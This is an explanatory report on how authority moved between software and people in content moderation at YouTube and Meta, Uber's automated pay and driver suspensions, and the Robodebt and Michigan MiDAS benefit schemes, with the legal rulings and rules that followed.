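YouTube's software gained authority in March because fewer reviewers were available, not because the software had suddenly improved. Its capability does help to explain why the reviewers returned, since YouTube wanted them for decisions that the software made badly. Keeping the software in charge would have saved wages, but YouTube sells advertising around its creators' videos, so it had a commercial reason to limit wrongful removals, even though the creators bore most of the immediate loss.

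### What the law makes platforms pay for

American law gave YouTube little reason to worry about removing too much or too little. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. It also protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. Exceptions include federal crimes and copyright, and since May 2026 platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. For most other posts, platforms face almost no legal liability for either mistake, though they still have to consider how advertisers, users and politicians will react.

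European law makes it riskier for platforms to leave illegal content up. A platform is not liable for an illegal post it does not know about, but once it knows, it must act promptly to avoid liability. A separate regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. Kayyali notes that such laws have pushed platforms to automate, although the European Union also expects them to protect fundamental rights. Wrongly removing a post is less likely to bring a comparable penalty, so a cautious platform has reason to lower its threshold for removal.

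The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, gives users some protection against wrongful removal. A platform must explain its decision and say whether it used automation. It must also let users complain free of charge, and may not decide those complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". Qualified staff must supervise the process. Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

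The appeal rule leaves the first decision to software. If European users appealed as rarely as YouTube's creators did in 2020, about 97 in 100 removals would stand without the human involvement that the rule requires on appeal. Even when users do appeal, a reviewer who spends a few seconds confirming the software's decision has formal authority but little real authority, like the manager with 400 refunds to approve.

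The DSA also requires platforms to report on their use of automation and to send their reasons for each removal to a public database. Researchers can use these records to calculate the share of removals that software decided alone, but the result depends on the threshold. In the harassment example, if reviewers judged every post in the queue correctly, software would account for 21 per cent of removals at a threshold of 0.95 and 59 per cent at 0.80. This share also excludes every post that software left up.

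Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that, for most kinds of violation, software finds more than 90 per cent of the content Meta acts on before anyone reports it. This figure measures detection, which is easy to confuse with deciding what to do about the content. Some of those posts then go to reviewers, although most removals of violating posts and accounts are automatic.

### Meta's retreat in January 2025

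On January 7, 2025, Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's software would stop searching for less serious violations, and that Meta would wait for a user to report them before acting. The software would still search for illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta also decided to require more confidence that a post broke its rules before removing it, end its American fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hate speech.

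Meta said it cut back automated moderation because it was making too many mistakes. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong. The company switched off some of its least reliable systems, raised thresholds on others and sometimes required several checks before a removal. EFF, a digital rights group, said that less automated flagging and more staff for appeals were good ideas in theory, but it condemned the changes that allowed more hateful posts.

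The political setting had also changed, as the announcement came less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. WYSU (2025), a public radio station, reported that Zuckerberg had been trying to win Trump's favour before the changes and had called the election a "cultural tipping point". Kayyali points out that platforms had cited the 10 to 20 per cent error rate many times before. The mistakes were real, but Meta had long known about them, so politics probably explains the timing better than any discovery about the software.

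Meta later reported that it had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent. These are reductions in the number of mistakes, which falls whenever Meta removes less, even if each removal is just as likely to be wrong. In the third quarter Meta published its first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, which were more than 90 per cent on Facebook and 87 per cent on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* put the corresponding numbers of mistaken removals at more than 36.5 million and 16.2 million.

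Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people check samples of the content Meta has acted on, so precision does not measure what the company missed. To measure that, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Prevalence changed little for most kinds of rule-breaking content, but it rose for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
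|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More such posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The new labelling prevents a direct comparison between the start and end of the table. But Meta acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes caused a rise in the second quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* observed that even small percentages matter on a platform with billions of posts a day. Social Media Today reported that automated detection of bullying and harassment fell by 12 per cent early that year. SMEX (2025) argues that Meta's hate speech figures may also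 be misleading because the company changed its rules, and posts that are now allowed no longer count as violations.

Reviewers did not recover the authority that the software lost. When Meta stops searching for a kind of post, posts of that kind stay up without a decision unless someone reports them. Users gained some power to start a review but not to decide its outcome. Meanwhile, Meta gave large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, the authority to take posts out of the queue for human review if the models classified them with high confidence as breaking no rule, so that reviewers could concentrate on more doubtful ones.

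### Meta's change of March 2026

By March 2026 Meta planned to delegate much more moderation to AI. Over the next few years, it would introduce more advanced systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods", and would rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among the vendors that supplied reviewers. Meta said people would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

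In early tests, Meta's new systems caught twice as much content offering or seeking sex as its review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. They also stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looked harmless to a reviewer on its own. The systems worked in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta's earlier methods covered about 80 languages.

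Three months later, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests and that Meta wanted to exceed 90 per cent for some content types by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives a similar account. As other outlets retold the story, it became a claim that AI had already replaced half of Meta's human moderation and would soon replace more than 90 per cent.

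Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, credited Axios but reported a share of review requests as a share of staff. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) omitted that the plan covered only some types of content. These differences matter because Meta could automate half of its review requests without dismissing half of its reviewers, for example by giving them harder cases that take longer.

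Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision for the first half of 2026 as around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. Its main findings do not include the share of reviews that people still carry out, so they do not show how close Meta is to its target.

### Better models or lower costs

The Financial Times reported that the change would save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality. It says that in tests since March its language models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and caught 10 per cent more violations.

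Both explanations could be true, because the savings would favour automation even if decisions did not improve. Suppose a reviewer costs 20 cents a decision and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while a model costs 1 cent, and each error costs Meta $1 in complaints and lost business. The 19 cents saved on each decision would cover 19 extra errors per 100 decisions, so Meta would gain from any model that was wrong less than 29 per cent of the time. That includes a model that made 13 per cent fewer errors than the reviewer, for an error rate of 8.7 per cent, but also one that was wrong 20 per cent of the time. The explanations predict different choices only when models are cheaper than people but worse. In that case, Meta's stated condition would keep people in charge, while cost-cutting would not.

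Some of the timing fits the cost explanation. The Decoder says that LLMs took over half of the requests in 2025. If so, Meta made much of the change before it publicly promised to wait for consistently better performance, and before the tests it now cites. Meta had some earlier evidence, and reported in May 2025 that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in selected policy areas. But some of its employees warned that the rollout was too fast.

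Meta was also under pressure to save money. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* covers both the March announcement and a Reuters report from the previous week that Meta might lay off at least 20 per cent of its workforce, partly to offset its spending on AI. A Meta spokesperson called the report speculative. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a later Reuters investigation into plans to shrink many teams by 60 per cent, on the assumption that AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before. Those plans covered the whole company, so they are only indirect evidence about moderation. Social Media Today suggests another commercial motive, that Meta needed to use its own AI to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars it was investing.

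However, Meta had been paying outside reviewers for years and already wanted to spend less on them. Its older classifiers struggled with satire and changing slang, which large language models are supposed to handle better. Instagram's precision rose from just over 87 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92 per cent in the first half of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, a drop Meta attributes to large language models.

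All of these figures come from Meta, and AI may now influence the measurements as well as the moderation decisions. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, Meta said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. If those tools miss the same kinds of posts as the moderation models, the posts will stay up without raising the reported prevalence.

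Better models are probably the main reason Meta could automate this work in 2025 and 2026 but not in 2020, when YouTube had to bring its reviewers back. The expected savings probably explain more of Meta's speed than the better models do, and why it went ahead while some employees still doubted that the models were ready.

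## Automated dispatch, pay and dismissal on work platforms

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Ola use software to assign trips, set pay and suspend drivers' accounts. Researchers call this algorithmic management because the software does much of what a supervisor would otherwise do. A wrongful suspension usually hurts a driver more than a wrongful removal hurts the author of a post, because the driver immediately loses income. European law restricts important decisions made by software alone, and drivers have used that law against both companies.

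### One driver's trips, pay and account

Uber's app offered Kola Oba, a driver in London, a trip for £23 and offered a colleague the same trip for £27, according to The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск*, which relays a Guardian report. Oba suspects that he got the lower offer because he had often accepted cheap trips. Uber said the difference came from location data, dynamic pricing, promotions and tests, not from his history.

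Uber's software chooses a driver for a trip before it sets the driver's pay. It uses "batched matching", which pairs a group of waiting passengers with a group of drivers. Suppose Anna is two minutes from one driver and three from another, while Ben is four minutes from the first driver and twelve from the second. If the software sends Anna the nearest car, the two passengers wait 14 minutes in total. If it sends her the second driver and Ben the first, they wait seven. The first driver then has a longer drive to his pickup, and never learns that he could have been sent to Anna.

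*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that Uber's UK fares used to depend on time and distance. The company kept a fixed share, at first 20 per cent and later 25 per cent. At the later rate, a driver earned £15 from a £20 fare. Early in 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. The software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the route, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and factors Uber does not disclose. A driver might earn £14 from each of two similar trips, with one passenger paying £24 and the other £13, and Uber would lose £1 on the second.

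Oba can refuse any trip, so he has formal authority over which ones he takes. However, some drivers told Binns and colleagues that they accepted poor offers because they feared the software would send them fewer offers if they refused.

Software can also stop a driver from working. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber temporarily suspended some drivers whom its systems had flagged for suspected fraud. The systems checked for unnecessary detours that inflated fares and for drivers who accepted trips without intending to complete them.

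### Why platforms automate management

A traditional minicab office employs a controller who takes calls and sends out cars. Uber matched passengers and drivers by app from the start, so it had no controllers who could resist automation as the NYSE's members did.

The software's capability and competition between platforms explain automated dispatch well. Software can compare hundreds of cars before a human controller has found one, and passengers who have to wait may open a rival's app. Wages alone would not have ruled out human dispatch. A controller who earned £12 an hour and spent 30 seconds on each trip would cost 10p a trip, while Uber's 25 per cent share of a £20 fare was £5.

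They explain automated suspension less well, because a driver suspected of fraud can usually wait an hour for someone to read his file. Here the platform's share of the losses matters more. In a hypothetical case, software flags 10,000 drivers a year, 500 of them innocent, and each innocent driver loses £750 while suspended. If careful review costs £10 a case and prevents 60 per cent of the wrongful suspensions, it would cost the platform £100,000 and save drivers £225,000. But other drivers would take most of the missed trips, so the platform might lose only £20 from each wrongful suspension. Review would then save it £6,000, and a platform that considered only its own costs would leave the decision to software.

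The economics of automated dispatch depend on a supply of waiting drivers who cost the platform little. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers, not independent contractors, and that their working time included waiting for a trip. Binns and colleagues report that Uber still pays only for time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. "They have no cost, but we have cost," one driver told them. Drivers' legal status varies between countries. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) reports that a Dutch appeal court refused in January 2026 to classify all Uber drivers as employees.

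Platforms also have few managers for each driver. ECO's *Motoristas movem ação contra a Uber por violação de dados e remunerações* (2026) reported that Uber planned to cut 10 per cent of its staff, or about 3,300 people. That implies about 33,000 employees worldwide, including engineers and lawyers, whereas a single European lawsuit concerns some 241,000 drivers.

### Pay before and after dynamic pricing

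Binns and colleagues studied 1.5 million trips by 258 UK Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. They used Uber's own records of fares, payments and waiting times, which outsiders cannot normally see. The drivers requested these records through Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit that campaigns for platform workers, using their right under European and British law to a copy of the data a company holds about them.

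| | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. They do not deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell by 14 per cent if waiting time is counted as work, but by only 3 per cent if it is not, so most of the fall came from longer waits. The figures imply that drivers were busy for about 60 per cent of their time on the app before the change and 53 per cent afterwards.

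Uber's average share of each fare supports its claim that its cut has remained stable, but Binns and colleagues found that it now takes a larger share of higher fares. If Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £30 fare, its average share is 25 per cent, but it keeps £13 of the £40 that passengers paid, compared with £10 at a flat 25 per cent. The average amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose from £8.47 per hour of the driver's work between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after dynamic pricing was introduced.

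Of the 114 drivers with records covering the year before and the year after, 21 earned more per hour and 93 earned less. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in hours or experience, though those who earned more tended to accept a larger share of the trips they were offered.

Pay also became harder for drivers to predict from past trips, at least for a time. The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as its length and the time of day. A score of 1 meant perfect predictions, and a negative score meant predictions worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber doesn't change it again.

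The study cannot show how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay. Drivers said Uber had recruited many newcomers at about the same time, which would make drivers wait longer for trips under any pricing system. The 258 volunteers are also a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and people who ask a campaign group for help may be unhappier than most. The evidence that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip is much stronger, because this variation follows directly from the new system.

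New technology does not fully explain the timing. Uber was already varying its prices with demand by 2015, when researchers studied its "surge" pricing in American cities. In February 2022, to comply in part with the Supreme Court's ruling, Uber began to take payment from UK passengers directly and said that a service fee was "no longer suitable". It introduced dynamic pricing a year later. The ruling, which gave drivers more rights, may therefore have made it easier for Uber to abandon the fixed commission, although better prediction software may also have helped.

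### The Amsterdam rulings

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person request human intervention and contest the decision. In *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*, Ropes & Gray expected a case brought by former Uber drivers to test these safeguards.

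On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in that case, a second case against Uber and a case against Ola. Uber had sent the former drivers messages saying that it had closed their accounts for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four messages did not specify what the driver had done, and Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final.

Uber argued that people in its "Operational Risk team" had decided whether to close drivers' accounts (EU Law Analysis, 2021). A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Nobody at Uber had personal contact with the drivers, and Uber gave no examples of its risk team speaking to any (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The appeal court concluded that the team's involvement was little more than symbolic (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

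The legal test is whether human review is meaningful. In a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every case does not make an automated decision a human one. The court in effect asked whether Uber's staff had real authority over the decisions, and Uber could not show that they did.

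The other two cases were about what platforms must reveal. Drivers asked Uber about batched matching, pricing and average ratings. WageIndicator reports that they asked Ola for information including each driver's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and how the company allocated journeys. The court recognised a right to meaningful information about the logic of such systems, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*. Eurofound adds that the companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand a decision.

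In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying with an earlier order in a dispute over the dismissal of two drivers. Each additional day of delay would add €4,000.

### The fine of August 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, following a complaint that a French human rights association made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

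Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions were usually brief and that software had never permanently deactivated a driver by itself. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. However, the fine also covers temporary suspensions, and the incidents took place from 2018 to 2022.

A fine of this size could make human review cheaper than automated suspension. In the earlier example, review cost the platform £94,000 more than it saved. It would break even if each wrongful suspension it prevented avoided an expected penalty of about £313. But the Dutch fine came six years after the complaint, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines on appeal, so managers deciding whether to hire reviewers may give it less weight than its size suggests.

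### New rules in Europe and California

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is more specific than Article 22 of the GDPR. It requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the training and authority to overrule the software, and protect them from punishment for doing so. These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees. The directive also creates a presumption of employment, which a platform can try to rebut.

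EU governments have until December 2, 2026, to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and some will be late. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) called progress across the EU slow and reported that the main Czech provisions should take effect on January 1, 2027. Germany had not published a draft by September 28, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee* found that Hungary had taken no steps.

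California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee that this happened. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called it the first law of its kind in the United States.

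California's SB 947 will not protect drivers who work as independent contractors, so it leaves out many of the people whose work software manages most closely. A broader bill would have covered them, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to its notice requirements and its limits on using customer ratings. An earlier version of SB 947 also covered contractors, but ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that legislators removed the protections for gig workers.

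SB 947 also sets a small civil penalty of $500 per violation (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). A company that saved $10 by skipping each review would save money overall if it expected to be penalised for fewer than one in 50 skipped reviews, although lawsuits could cost it more. The law makes those lawsuits easier for employees to win, because once an employee has shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

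### Whether human review corrects the software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that requiring them to review its decisions can do harm. An agency can adopt a poor system and avoid responsibility for the results by pointing to the person who reviews its decisions. The review also makes the system look safer than it is, so legislators and the public ask fewer questions about whether the agency should use it. Green was writing about governments, but companies can use human reviewers in the same way.

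California's law is open to this criticism, because the reviewer may corroborate a decision using the same data as the software. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a courier because her phone's location records show long stops. The reviewer opens the records, sees the stops and confirms the dismissal. If the courier only appeared to have stopped because her phone had lost its signal, the reviewer would repeat the software's mistake, and the company could truthfully tell her that a person had checked the decision.

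Defenders of review reply that this describes bad review. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a post by a company that sells compliance services, argues that reviewers need training, enough time, evidence from both sides and the power to reverse a deactivation. The Amsterdam court's test and the Platform Work Directive contain similar conditions. A reviewer who phoned the courier could learn about the lost signal, which the software could not detect from its own records.

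Green accepts that effective oversight might be a reasonable compromise, so the disagreement is mostly about how often organisations will provide it. Their incentives support his pessimism, because good review costs the platform money and mainly benefits drivers, while a quick confirmation costs far less and satisfies a careless inspector. A law that requires review therefore needs a way to check the quality of that review. Regulators could, for instance, put known false alarms in the queue and count how many reviewers catch.

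### How far the law has moved authority

In Europe, the law has given people formal authority over permanent dismissals, and probably some real authority too. Uber says its policies now include human reviews and chances to dispute a suspension, and the Amsterdam rulings give it a strong reason to make those reviews more than symbolic. But the regulator's findings concern events that ended in 2022, and most public evidence about Uber's reviewers since then comes from Uber.

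Software still decides pay and dispatch. In September 2026 WIE's international foundation filed a claim against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* argues that setting a driver's pay and choosing who gets a trip are also solely automated decisions under Article 22. Economists working for the claimants estimate that two-thirds of the UK drivers in their data lost an average of £5,337 a year. Uber rejects the claims and says drivers are free to decline any trip after seeing the destination and pay.

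If the claim succeeds, Uber could return to a published rate for time and distance rather than have a person approve each fare, which would be impractical. Managers would set the rate in advance, and drivers could examine and dispute it. People would then regain authority over pay by setting limits before the software starts, much as trading firms do.

So far, drivers may have gained more from their right to see data than from any requirement for human review. Binns and colleagues used data obtained through that right as evidence, and WIE used it to estimate lost income. Around the end of 2024, Uber also began to show drivers its average share of their fares each week. Drivers can use that figure to decide whether to keep working for Uber, but they cannot see Uber's share of a particular trip or negotiate a different share.

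## Robodebt and other automated benefit decisions

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government let software raise debts against hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Unlike a ride-hailing company, a government benefits agency has no rivals, so competitive pressure should do little to explain why it automated.

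A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, investigated Robodebt. Royal Commissions are public inquiries that can compel people to give evidence. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of what went wrong.

### Averaging a year's income

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when their income falls. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to the Department of Human Services. The tax office held employers' records, which often gave only a total for the financial year. Robodebt's software compared the two and, when they differed, sent the recipient a request to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or simply agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights the employer had listed. It then raised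 a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income implied a lower benefit.

Suppose a waitress earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 during the financial year. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

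| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit based on averaged earnings | None | A$50 |
| Debt | None | A$450 |

The 13 false debts total A$5,850, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty would raise that to A$6,435. If the employer had given the dates of the job, the software would have spread her pay over the first 13 fortnights and found no debt.

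Averaging works for someone who earns the same all year. If the waitress had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the debt would have been real. But people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or become irregular, so the method was least reliable for the people the department applied it to.

### The checks that staff used to make

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year its staff chose about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result was accurate.

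Robodebt's designers planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years. Staff would have needed about 43 years to complete them at the old rate. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The department avoided this work by making recipients disprove the debts. They had to find evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would go online instead.

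In effect, the software raised a debt unless the recipient contested it, and many recipients did not know they had to. Letters went to old addresses and to online accounts that people had stopped checking. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

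### The savings and the legal warnings

The Liberal-National Coalition won the 2013 election promising to control spending. In January 2015 the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That May's budget included a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The government later extended the scheme to more years. InQueensland (2023) reports that planned savings reached A$4.7 billion, but the scheme delivered only A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run.

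Officials knew about the legal problem before the budget. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff there said it could produce incorrect debts. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the law would have to change, and Morrison approved further work on that basis.

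By March 3, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new law was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the government would assess income as before. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on March 25. The Royal Commission pointed out that making averaging lawful would have required Parliament to change people's past entitlements, which would have provoked strong opposition.

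### How the scheme lasted until 2019

By January 2017, newspapers were publishing many stories about false debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. Human Services paused the online system to improve it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort". When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning but told him, untruthfully, that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address it. In April he concluded that the system complied with the law, and ministers cited his report for years.

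Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services obeyed each ruling in that case but kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal the rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people knew about them. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts.

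In a 2018 draft, outside solicitors advised that averaging was unlawful, but the government neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it. The government found two Federal Court cases in 2019 harder to ignore. In the first, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero instead of asking the court to approve averaging, but it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September he advised that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging. It then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt.

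Litigation therefore ended Robodebt. Bad publicity had only interrupted it in 2017, and the government that introduced it stayed in office until 2022. In 2018, Australian employers had begun sending pay records to the tax office every payday, which would later make averaging largely unnecessary, but the government stopped because its own lawyer expected it to lose in court.

### What Robodebt cost

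In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off A$1.751 billion in debts. Estimates of the number affected vary because some people never paid. Eureka Street's *Robodebt* reports that 526,000 people received false demands, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives a figure of more than 440,000.

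The recipients' lawyers also won them compensation. The Federal Court approved a A$112 million settlement in June 2021, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as covering legal costs and interest for some group members. The recipients appealed in 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The court approved that agreement on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which implies an average of A$3,800 each. Payments should start before the end of 2026.

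The inquiry also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made during its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

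### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared unemployment claims with employers' wage records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two did not match. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). If a claimant did not reply within ten days, or gave an answer that the software treated as suspicious, MiDAS could find the claimant guilty of fraud. The state then demanded repayment and added a penalty of up to four times that amount.

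MiDAS operated without human backup from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, and examined cases as old as 2007, according to Government Technology. The often-quoted 93 per cent error rate comes from a partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that the state had re-examined 22,427 of them, finding no fraud in 20,965.

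A larger review in 2017 covered people who had not appealed.

| Cases the state reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|
| 22,427 decided by the computer alone (2016) | 93% |
| 22,589 started by the computer and passed to an investigator (2017) | 44% |
| All 62,784 cases in the 2017 review | About 70% |

The total comes from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), and the figure for investigators from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency. Together they imply that the state reversed about 85 per cent of the 40,195 cases in the 2017 review that had not gone to an investigator. Investigators seem to have prevented many mistakes, although the computer may also have sent them stronger cases. They still let many false accusations through, as Green's criticism of human oversight would predict.

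Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. In most of the cases reversed in 2017, the agency said, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases that staff had handled, attributes 72 per cent of reversals to averaged quarterly wages. Under averaging, a man who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in every week he claimed benefits.

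Michigan took authority back from MiDAS faster than Australia ended Robodebt. Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and that August the state began requiring trained staff to make all fraud findings. It agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and refunded $20.8 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled that case for $20 million. The state has since hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan.

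### Incentives, incompetence or sincere belief

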